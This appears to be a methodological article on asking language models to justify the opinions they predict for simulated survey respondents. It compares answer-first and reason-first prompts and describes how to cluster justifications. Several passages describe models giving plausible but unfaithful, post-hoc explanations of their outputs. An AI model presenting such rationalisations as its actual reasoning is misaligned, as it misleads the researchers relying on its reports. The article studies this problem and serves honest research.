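# Asking a language model for the reasons behind its predicted stances, and how far to trust the answers

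## What a model's justification could be evidence of

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Researchers use such models to predict people's opinions. They describe a person to the model (for example, a retired teacher of 68 who lives in a small town and votes for a certain party), ask a survey question, and record the model's answer for that person. This answer, which may be support, opposition or a point on a scale, is a *predicted stance*. The instruction to answer as the person, or to predict for them, is a *persona prompt*. A model can also output a stance for a whole group or, when the prompt describes nobody, for itself. Much of the appeal is that using a model is cheaper than running a survey. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) notes that surveys are expensive and that models mimic human answers to a notable degree, especially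 when the prompt supplies contextual information.

Many prompts ask a model for a predicted stance and the reasons for it, which are called a *justification*. One template in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) requires a label and then a step-by-step account of how the person's background influenced the choice, with a warning that a reply without detailed reasoning will count as invalid. According to *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), justifications help researchers judge whether the output is consistent and whether the model has captured the person, and open answers can reveal attitudes that a fixed list of options would hide. Researchers who collect thousands of justifications sort them by meaning. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with sentences from political answers because the reasons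 may reveal values that the stances do not measure.

Whether we can read the most common reasons in such a collection as the reasons behind the predictions depends on how the model produces the text and what we take that text to describe.

### How the stance and the justification come about

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next token, wₙ₊₁, given the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) splits each step further. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, the state determines a score for every possible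 next token, and a selection rule picks one. The rule may always pick the token with the highest score, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero there is almost no randomness.

The stance and the justification are two stretches of the same text, so whichever comes second depends on whichever came first. Write x for the prompt, s for the stance and j for the justification. In an *answer-first* reply, where the stance precedes the justification, the probability of the whole is

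P(s, j | x) = P(s | x) × P(j | x, s).

Suppose the model gives "support" a probability of 0.7 and "oppose" 0.3, and then samples "oppose". The justification will then very probably defend opposition. If the model had sampled "support", the justification would have defended support, although the model's state before sampling was the same in both cases. In a *reason-first* reply, the second factor becomes P(s | x, j). The words of the justification can then influence the stance, but the prompt can also influence it directly, in ways that don't show up in the justification.

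Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

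Shkolnikov ran a stricter version on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had an identical transcript up to that point, and therefore an identical state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When later asked for the choice, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt had instead named a secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. After sampling had produced a choice, the models' explanations supported it. In a control where the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, the models recovered the supplied reason.

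A stance on a policy differs from a number picked from one to ten because a persona prompt may put nearly all the probability on one answer before the reply begins. The justification may then list the same considerations that made that answer likely. Shkolnikov's control is mildly encouraging, since the models could report a reason that really was in the context. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is not enough to establish that the stated reason was at work before the answer. The explanation may be a *post-hoc justification*, composed to fit an answer that was already settled.

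There is some evidence that a model is more likely to stick with an earlier answer when the prompt shows it as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found this tendency in a model, and found that it disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant. An answer-first justification always follows an answer that the context presents as the model's own.

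### Three things a justification may report

A model's justification for a stance can be a claim about the reasons real people have for it, the reasons the model attributes to the person it simulates, or the causes of the model's own output. The same justification can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) turned 514 respondents to a German survey into persona prompts, each with 57 attributes. They had GPT-4o mini predict, on a scale from 1 to 6, how willing each person would be to vote for a party that wants to phase out new combustion-engine cars. In each of the simulation's 16 rounds, the prompt also contained the person's earlier answers and the current level of support in the state and the country. For one respondent, who had given the highest level of support in the survey, the model kept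 outputting 6. In its justification, it cited strong concern for the climate and wrote, "my decision is primarily driven by my personal values".

The sentence could well be true as a claim about real people's reasons. Many Germans who want combustion cars gone presumably want this because of the climate. But only people can confirm this, and there is reason to be cautious about using models in their place. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities and found that the models may misrepresent groups and understate the differences within them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Requests for deletion appeared in 29.6% of the human answers and 11.1% of the model-written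 ones. The model-written answers also contained more themes (a median of four, against one) and were more similar to each other. A researcher who counted themes in the model-written answers would have misjudged what people wanted.

The sentence is best supported as a claim about *the simulated person*, because the persona includes climate attitudes and a character with those attitudes would talk this way. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling procedure, from the characters it generates. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, while the simulator, on their account, has none. The simulator keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one in advance. Each justification is therefore one draw from that range, and a second draw may give the same person a different motive. A justification can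 still be wrong about the simulated person, for instance if the person complains about petrol prices when the prompt says they have no car.

The sentence looks much worse as an account of *the causes of the output*. When the researchers replaced a climate-forward prompt style with a neutral one, the prediction for the same respondent fell from 6 to 4 in the third round and stayed there. It remained high with a neutral prompt in German. The temperature was zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is only one respondent, and the runs may have differed in more than style, because each round also fed in the support levels that the other simulated respondents had produced. Still, something other than the respondent's values, which were the reason given in the justification, changed the prediction by two points on a six-point scale.

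A *driver* of a predicted stance is a feature of the input, or a consideration represented in the model, that would change the stance if it were changed. A driver can be something nobody would offer as a reason, such as the language of the prompt. Good predictions do not reveal what the drivers are. *LLMs as survey respondents* examines whether models match human answers through inference from knowledge, or merely because questions with similar wording tend to get similar answers. Three models generally did better than two baselines that used only the similarity between questions, which suggests that the models rely on more than similarity but does not show what else they rely on.

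A justification can also be accurate about what caused a prediction but wrong about the people it describes. For example, a model might predict that a farmer opposes a climate policy because it has learned a stereotype about farmers, and then output that stereotype, which is quite possibly false, as its justification.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

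A justification is faithful only to the extent that it accurately describes what caused the model's output. Matching word for word what real voters say about combustion cars does not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of the assessment. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one, so their ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system reached its answers.

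Finally, they concede that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation departs from the process it describes. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

The current literature is wary of the justifications that language models write for their own outputs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe them as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cite a growing number of experiments that cast doubt on them. They give several reasons for doubt. The model generates the justification by the same process as the prediction, without information about that process, though whether models have any access to their own processing is disputed. Asking for a justification may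 itself change the decision. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes a justification more welcome but not more accurate. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, also find it unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it presents to users.

None of this proves that a given justification is unfaithful. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

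### When people report their own reasons

Psychologists found the same problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked outright. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at a later answer. For example, "Ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of intended answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Students who answered "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

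Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a response, using theories their culture supplies, rather than consulting a record of what went on in their heads. Outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses as the people who had taken part. On this account, a report is right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one, and a study of job applications supported this. Participants' reports of what had affected their judgement of an applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but their reports of what had affected how much they liked her correlated at −0.31. Outsiders were about as accurate as participants on both.

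Other psychologists disputed that study's statistics and argued that people have more access to their mental processes than the paper allows. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the factor the experimenters manipulated.

The stockings result shows that position mattered across the group, but not that any particular shopper's reason was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants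 noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in at most 26% when every form of detection was counted. Their reasons for choices they had never made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some cited features that only the face they had been handed had. Others described the face they had originally picked, so traces of the real choice sometimes survived.

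The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. A year later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a continuation of the 1977 work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with people comparing pairs of chatbot replies, and they failed to detect 91% of the swaps. Wu also ran a version on fifteen language models, telling each that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often when their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

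These experiments studied people, so they cannot settle how a language model produces its justifications, but they do suggest a useful comparison. If an outsider who had read only the persona prompt and the predicted stance could have written the same justification, the model's version is no better evidence about its own processing than the outsider's guess. We should expect this to happen often, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which contains plausible reasons for almost any opinion.

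### An invented example: 400 residents and a congestion charge

In this invented example, a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. A researcher writes short descriptions of 400 residents, 200 Democrats and 200 Republicans. Each description includes the resident's party and other details, such as age, income and how they get to work. The model predicts whether each resident supports or opposes the charge and writes one justification for each prediction.

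| Invented data | Predicted support | Predicted opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Republicans | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All residents | 220 | 180 | 400 |

Many of the 180 justifications for opposition cite cost. A typical one reads: "The fee would be a real burden for someone who has to drive to work." None of the 400 justifications mentions party, but the model predicts support for 80% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans.

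Cost may have driven the predictions. If the Republicans in the descriptions drive to work more often, a model that considered only the expense would still produce a gap between the parties. The party label may equally have driven the predictions, and the model may have added cost afterwards as something an opponent of the charge would say. Or the label may have changed how heavily the same expense counted. The absence of party from the justifications does little to show which of these explains the 400 predictions. People seldom give their party as their reason for opposing a fee, just as the shoppers never mentioned position, and a model that plays a resident convincingly would leave party out too.

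## Eliciting the stance and the reasons

What a researcher can learn from a set of justifications depends partly on the prompt used to produce them. In the invented congestion-charge example, none of the 400 justifications mentions political party. If the prompt asked only for the resident's reasons, that may explain the omission.

### Whose stance and whose reasons

A researcher can ask for the stance of a described person, of a group, of the model itself, or of whoever wrote a given text. When the prompt describes a person, the model usually writes as that person, and the justification is a claim about them. When the prompt asks about a group, the model summarizes what many people supposedly think, which the researcher can compare with a survey but cannot tie to any one person's answer. When the prompt asks for the model's own stance, the researcher has no description to alter and no human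 answer to compare with. In *stance detection*, where the model judges the stance of a text, the researcher can check the reasons against the text.

The wording of the request for reasons also matters. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o mini write one sentence on the beliefs that motivate a simulated person's answer. This request makes sense if the aim is to learn what such people might think. But a model that follows it will leave out anything that is not one of the person's beliefs, such as the effect of a party label on the prediction. A researcher who wants to know what drove the prediction should also ask which details of the description most affected it, though the model's reply may be wrong.

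### Answer-first or reason-first

The two prompts below differ only in the order of the stance and the reason. The first is answer-first:

> Resident: [description]. The city proposes a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Predict whether this resident supports or opposes the fee. On the first line, write only SUPPORT or OPPOSE. On the second line, give the main reason for your prediction in one sentence.

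The second is reason-first:

> Resident: [description]. The city proposes a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Predict whether this resident supports or opposes the fee. On the first line, give the main reason for your prediction in one sentence. On the second line, write only SUPPORT or OPPOSE.

The first prompt can lead to post-hoc justification. The second lets the reason influence the stance, which may change the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a resident will support the fee when asked for the stance alone, but predicts opposition after writing a sentence about the fee's cost. That sentence may well explain the second prediction, but it does not explain the first, which may be the one the researcher wanted to understand.

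Putting the reason first does not guarantee that it affects the stance. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared the two orders on tasks such as picking the sentence that defies common sense, and found no gain in faithfulness from explaining first. This is possibly, according to the paper, because the models did not need to reason in advance to do the tasks. Predicting a stance may often be similar, since a few words of the description can make one answer very likely. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models selected evidence from a text and wrote an explanation, in either order. The evidence they selected was largely the same both ways, with an average overlap of 0.87 (1 would mean identical selections). That test reordered evidence and explanation rather than stance and reason, but it suggests that the prompt can determine much of a reply whichever part comes first.

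Having a model write an explanation before it gives a stance can make the stance less accurate. Yuan, Xi and Singh (2024), in *Reasoner Outperforms*, trained small models to detect the stance of tweets on topics such as abortion and atheism. Their largest model scored 78.8 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) after training on the stance alone, and 72.3 after training to write an explanation first. The explanation-first version did worse at every size they tried, because poor explanations often led to wrong stances. They trained a separate model for each order, so the gap may not appear in a large model when only the prompt changes.

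### A score followed by a letter

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) reports a large answer-first experiment with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The model is outdated, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models, but anyone who collects justifications today faces the same design problems.

They simulated answers to seven questions from the Cooperative Election Study, an annual online survey of about 60,000 Americans. They described people by ideology (five groups), age (four), gender (two) and race (two), which makes 80 combinations. They collected 100 replies for each combination and question, or 56,000 in total, for about $18. They estimated that a human survey of this size would cost at least 1,000 times as much.

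For each reply, the model had to give a "Position score" on the survey's own scale and then write a one-paragraph letter to the editor from the described person's perspective. The researchers arrived at this prompt by trial and error. Their first version asked only for a letter. They then added a score from 1 to 5, which generally agreed with the letter, but the model wrote it in varying formats, which made it hard to extract without reading each reply. The model also sometimes reversed the scale, so the same position could be scored 1 or 5. The researchers fixed the formatting by specifying the exact form of the score and placing it before the letter, and they fixed the reversals by stating what the lowest and highest scores meant. Reversed scores would be especially damaging to a study of reasons, because arguments for a policy would be recorded as reasons for opposing it.

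They judged each version of the prompt by reading the model's replies, without comparing them to the human answers. This reduced the risk of tuning the prompt to fit those answers.

The simulated answers closely tracked the differences between ideological groups on most questions. The correlation with the survey was 98% for a complete ban on abortion and 97% for approval of the Supreme Court. The model did worse on differences by age, race and gender. For example, it did not reproduce the finding that older people feel safer around the police.

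Its worst failure concerned a statement that America should stay out of the war that began when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Survey respondents across the ideological range largely favoured involvement, but the model predicted much less support overall and opposition among very liberal people. The paper prints a letter from a simulated young liberal man, who argues that war kills too many people and costs too much money, that America should not act as the world's police force, and that the money should go to healthcare and education. In *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024), Schneier, Sanders and two co-authors recall that the simulated liberals likened intervention to the Iraq war, and they blame the model's training data, which ended in September 2021, before the invasion changed the politics of the issue.

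This is a good use of justifications. The scores showed that the model had put liberals on the wrong side, and the letters suggested that it had applied older left-wing arguments against intervention to a war that most liberals saw differently. A general tendency to agree with statements would not explain the pattern, because the simulated conservatives favoured intervention. The training cutoff is separate evidence for this explanation. The prompt mentioned the invasion, but the model could not have learned from its training data that President Biden would vocally support Ukraine.

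But the letters cannot confirm the explanation, because each was written after a score. Once a simulated liberal has given a score against involvement, we should expect an anti-war letter whatever produced the score. Sanders and colleagues warn that asking for the score first may significantly affect the response. They did not compare scores collected with and without a letter, so the effect of requesting the letter is unknown. They suggest giving models access to recent information, but did not test whether it would correct the Ukraine predictions. A simple test would add a few sentences about Biden's position and the course of the war to the same prompt, and compare the effect with that of an equally long passage on another subject.

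### Reasons written for a supplied answer

Researchers sometimes give a model the answer and ask only for the reasons. Yuan and colleagues did this to obtain explanations for training their small models. GPT-3.5 scored only 70.2 when asked for the stance of each tweet, so they had it complete a sentence that stated the correct stance and ended in "because". They call the resulting explanations faithful, meaning that they agree with the correct stance. The explanations can't be faithful in the sense that matters here, which is to reflect the model's reasons for choosing a stance, because GPT-3.5 didn't choose the stance it was explaining. Given its mediocre score, some of the explanations are probably for stances it would have rejected.

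It can be hard to recognise when a model has written reasons to fit an answer it was given. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gave a model the most popular survey answer in a demographic group and asked it to explain why the answer was popular. The model was told to hold back the conclusion until the end and derive it "in a natural, coherent manner". *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a survey question and an answer, and asked for the private reasoning a person does before answering, written in the first person in 60 to 120 words.

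Both methods are reasonable ways to produce training examples, but in the resulting texts the reasoning appears to lead to the answer, although the answer came first. These texts can show which arguments a model associates with a position but not how it arrived at that position, so researchers should keep them separate from justifications for the model's own predictions.

### Free text or a fixed format

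Stances are easier to analyse in a fixed format, while reasons are usually more informative in free text. Gong and colleagues used both, requiring a whole number for the stance and a text field for the justification. A fixed list of reasons would make counting easier, but it could lead the model to pick a reason it might not have mentioned otherwise, such as cost, and would exclude any reason the researcher left out. Free text avoids both problems, but the researcher then has to group thousands of differently worded sentences by meaning.

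Even a fixed format for the stance can affect the result. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options. Instead of using the written answer, some researchers use the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as its first token. In models trained to follow instructions, these probabilities often do not match the written answer. If researchers take stances from first-token probabilities and justifications from written replies, the justifications may therefore be for different stances from the ones recorded.

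A model can also quote evidence instead of arguing for an answer. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella, 2025) uses a model to extract the passages of a post that point towards each possible stance. One example post is by someone who used to oppose nuclear power but now thinks it should be part of the mix, so it contains evidence for both sides. Other parts of the system then rank the passages and predict the stance from them. For the invented residents, a researcher could ask which details of a description point towards support and which towards opposition. The model might then list the resident's party, which it had no reason to mention when speaking for the resident. The list would still show only which details the model can connect with a stance, not which ones it used to predict the stance.

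### One sample or many

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different stances and justifications. Even removing a comma can change a prediction. With one reply per resident, the researcher cannot tell a firm prediction from a near coin toss. If the model predicts support in six of ten replies for a resident and opposition in the other four, it will have written reasons for both stances, but neither set explains why the split is six to four rather than nine to one.

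Sampling a model more times does not necessarily produce more varied answers. Gong and colleagues took 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided Americans into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a randomly selected member of the group, giving the justification before the answer. They also asked it directly what share of the group would choose each answer. In 77% of the combinations, these direct estimates were closer to the survey's distribution than the sampled answers were.

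The simulated individuals varied far too little. The model was strongly biased towards the most probable answer, and in many combinations it gave the same answer all 20 times. Those 20 justifications are closer to rewordings of one prediction than to the reasons of 20 people, so a researcher who counts them separately will overstate the evidence.

Asking for the distribution directly gives better predictions, but it is less useful for studying reasons. The model writes one sentence about the whole group, so the researcher cannot compare the reasons given for support and for opposition. Researchers can also ask simulated individuals follow-up questions and give them new information partway through, which Gong and colleagues consider an advantage.

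### The same conversation or a new one

Sanders and colleagues sent each request separately so earlier replies could not affect later ones. If a researcher covers many residents in one conversation, the model may reuse a phrase from an earlier justification, which will then look like a widely shared reason.

Researchers must also decide whether to ask for a stance and its reasons together. Even when the model is told to give its stance first, the request for reasons is already in the prompt and can affect the prediction. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the stance alone and requesting reasons in a follow-up message. The model then justifies the prediction they wanted to explain, though the justification can still be post-hoc.

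A new conversation can supply the outsider's guess to compare with the original justification. The researcher shows the model the same description and stance, presents the stance as someone else's prediction, and asks for the likely reasons. The new conversation contains no record of how the model arrived at the first prediction.

### Justification or reasoning trace

Many recent models write a *reasoning trace*, working text that comes before the final reply. The stance can depend on the trace, but not on a justification written after the stance. Researchers should store the trace and the justification separately, because they may differ. A model could discuss a resident's party at length in the trace and then mention only cost in the justification.

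Reasoning traces seem to do little for accuracy when models simulate survey respondents. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models predict how 5,000 people answered questions from an international social survey. Turning on the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models, which makes them write a trace, improved accuracy by 0.51 and 0.89 percentage points. But these small gains do not show that the traces had little influence on the predictions. The models tested were generally right only 30–40% of the time, so many predictions could have changed from one wrong answer to another without affecting accuracy.

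Training can make more of the reasoning. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. The prompt named only a nationality, so each model had to learn its person's or party's positions from their survey answers. In the most successful version, the model first learned from example arguments, which for the Swiss and American data another model had written. It then answered each question several times, with the reasoning before the answer, and training made the better-scoring replies more likely. The score for a reply was

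R = 0.25F + 0.01L + C.

F is the number of correctly placed format markers, up to four. L is 0 if the reasoning has the desired length and falls by 1 for every token above or below it. C is 1 if the answer matches the survey and 0 otherwise.

This version beat the alternatives in most comparisons. The best model scored 70.7 on the Swiss candidates, where random guessing would score 50, and 45.4 on the Americans, where it would score 33.3. However, none of the alternatives used the same rewards without the reasoning, so these comparisons don't show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

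Because the formula does not reward true or relevant reasons, training of this kind favours any reasoning that helps the model reach the recorded answer, whether or not the person ever reasoned that way. Most traces were coherent and fitted the answer, but a model trained on a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might help other countries to build nuclear weapons, which the researchers thought an unlikely argument in that debate. Another model, asked about same-sex marriage, drifted into demanding areas free of street prostitution and then answered yes. If yes was the right answer, this reply could have scored as well as one with relevant reasons.

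### Collecting stances with and without reasons

Asking for reasons can change the prediction, so researchers should collect stances both with and without the request. The effect on accuracy seems to vary. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* reports no significant difference in accuracy or diversity between direct answers and answers that followed step-by-step reasoning, but Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for explanations made predictions worse.

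Gong and colleagues sent their direct requests both with and without a demand for a one-sentence justification. They measured how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the survey's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average distance was 0.090, and asking for a justification reduced it by 0.003. The predicted spread of answers became more realistic, while the predicted average answer moved slightly further from the true one. All three effects were statistically significant but small. The sentence that asked for the justification also told the model to infer the mean and spread of the answers, so the justification may not be the only cause of these effects. For simulated individuals, they always asked for a justification, so they did not measure its effect there.

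These studies compared accuracy, but a researcher who wants to interpret justifications needs to know how many individual predictions changed. Suppose that, in the invented example, the researcher repeats the 400 predictions without asking for reasons and again gets 220 in support and 180 in opposition, but 50 individual predictions differ: 25 residents have moved from support to opposition and 25 the other way. Random sampling may explain some of these changes, so the researcher runs the stance-only prompt a second time to check. If the two stance-only runs differ for 45 residents, the request for reasons probably made little difference. If they differ for only five, the request probably changed most of the 50 predictions, and the justifications for those residents explain stances that the model would not usually have predicted without the request.

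## Grouping thousands of justifications into a few reasons

A researcher who has collected free-text justifications has to decide which ones give the same reason. "The fee would be a real burden for someone who has to drive to work" and "She can't spare another $60 a month" share almost no words, but most readers would file both under cost. A *reason cluster* is a group of justifications, or of sentences from them, that express the same reason.

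Researchers form these clusters in two main ways. They can turn each text into numbers and run an algorithm that groups texts with similar numbers, or they can have a language model write a list of reasons and mark which ones each justification contains. Many tests of these methods used texts written by people, such as survey answers and adverts, so they only roughly indicate how well the methods work on model-written justifications.

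### Preparing the text

A justification often contains several reasons, so the researcher splits it into pieces before grouping them. Splitting by sentence is simple, but a sentence may contain two reasons or make no sense without the one before it. A language model can instead extract the individual reasons. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this with opinion essays in *Argument Collapse*. When one of them checked 30 essays by hand, all 134 supporting arguments the model had extracted were in the text, and it had missed no substantive ones. The model may reword what it extracts, so the researcher should keep the original sentence with each extracted reason.

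The next step is to remove boilerplate. Many justifications written for a persona open with a phrase like "As a 68-year-old retired teacher", and if these phrases stay in, the algorithm may group sentences by persona instead of by reason. The researcher should delete them only from the copy used for clustering, because a phrase such as "as a Republican" mentions a party, and the researcher may later want to count such mentions.

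Researchers often separate the justifications by stance as well. *Uncovering Latent Arguments in Social Media Messaging by Employing LLMs-in-the-Loop Strategy* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025) gives the example of two arguments about alternative energy, that it will create jobs and that it will take them away. The two have nearly the same subject and vocabulary, so an algorithm could easily group them together. Separating supporters from opponents beforehand prevents this, as long as the stance labels are right.

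The researcher then converts each piece of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026), one common embedding model produces 384 numbers per text and another produces 1,536. A usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

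cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value, so two embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

When each text's embedding has hundreds of numbers, most texts can end up at similar distances from each other, which makes dense groups hard to find. Many researchers therefore compress each embedding to a few numbers before clustering, and BERTopic, a popular software package, does this by default. But compression can distort the distances, so it is worth checking whether the main clusters still appear without it.

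### Three clustering algorithms

In *k-means*, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centre points, often at random, and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts and reassigns the texts, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. Every text ends up in a cluster, including texts that resemble nothing else in the collection.

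One way to choose k is to plot the total spread within clusters for many values of k and look for the "elbow", the point after which extra clusters reduce the spread only slightly. Another is the silhouette score. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a text well inside its cluster, about 0 for a text on the border between two clusters, and negative for a text that would fit better in another cluster. The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, with the highest average score.

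*DBSCAN* groups texts by density and determines the number of clusters itself. The researcher sets a radius, ε, and a minimum number of points, minPts. A text is a core point if at least minPts texts, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, along with any other texts within ε of a core point. DBSCAN labels everything else as noise. Because a cluster can extend through a chain of neighboring core points, two texts in it can be much further apart than ε.

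A single radius is a problem when models word one reason almost identically every time and another in many different ways. A small radius misses the reason with varied wording, while a large one may merge reasons that should stay separate. *HDBSCAN* in effect tries all radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them.

| Algorithm | Setting | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
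| k-means | k, the number of clusters | Narrower clusters; one reason may split into several |
| k-means | Number of random starts | Less dependence on an unlucky starting position |
| DBSCAN | ε, the radius | Fewer texts left out, but different reasons may merge |
| DBSCAN | minPts | More texts left out, especially those with rare reasons |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | Fewer clusters; rare reasons disappear |
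| HDBSCAN | Minimum samples (neighbours needed for a dense region) | More texts left out as noise |

### From clusters back to replies

A clustering algorithm doesn't name its groups. The researcher can label each cluster with the sentence nearest its centre, or show a language model several sentences from the cluster and ask what they have in common. Islam and Goldwasser used k-means to cluster Facebook adverts about climate policy and COVID-19 vaccines. They had GPT-4 summarise the five adverts nearest each centre and turn each summary into a one-sentence argument, then merged arguments whose cosine similarity was 0.70 or more. A label made this way describes the middle of the cluster and may fit texts at the edge badly.

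Some clusters contain no reason. "I oppose this fee" could easily be the most common sentence in the congestion-charge data, and the researcher has to remove such clusters by hand or with a model. The last step is to link the remaining clusters to the replies they came from and count each reply once per reason, even if three of its sentences repeat the same point. The counts measure how many replies give each reason, not how much that reason influenced the predictions.

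Linking texts to clusters trades coverage against accuracy. Islam and Goldwasser assigned an advert to the nearest argument only if it was close enough. After two rounds, their 213 climate arguments covered 44.4% of the adverts. They then checked a sample of the assignments by hand and found an F1 score of 88% for the quarter of adverts closest to their arguments, compared with 64% for the whole sample. A looser threshold would have covered more adverts, but probably with more mistakes. Islam and Goldwasser also warn that minority views may not form a cluster at all.

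### Wright and colleagues' study of political arguments

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure on a large scale in *LLM Tropes*, the study of values in political answers mentioned earlier. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." They wrote 21 personas, each with a single characteristic (an age, gender, nationality, social class or political orientation), and 20 versions of the instructions. This gave 62 × 21 × 20 = 26,040 replies per model, or 156,240 from six models. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were small and are now outdated.

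Half of the instructions made the model choose from four levels of agreement and explain its choice. The other half described a situation, such as a reporter on the street asking for an opinion, and let the model reply in its own words. The researchers looked for recurring reasons in about 70,000 of these free-form replies.

Open replies don't select a stance from fixed options, so the researchers used another model to label each reply's stance. Its labels matched their own for 87 of 100 replies when they treated agreeing and strongly agreeing as the same. For each statement, they separated supporting replies from opposing ones, split the replies into sentences, and embedded each sentence as 384 numbers. They clustered the sentences using DBSCAN with a radius of 0.15 and a minimum of 8 points. With cosine distance, this radius makes two sentences neighbours only if their similarity is at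 least 0.85. The researchers chose these values by hand to get clusters of a reasonable size.

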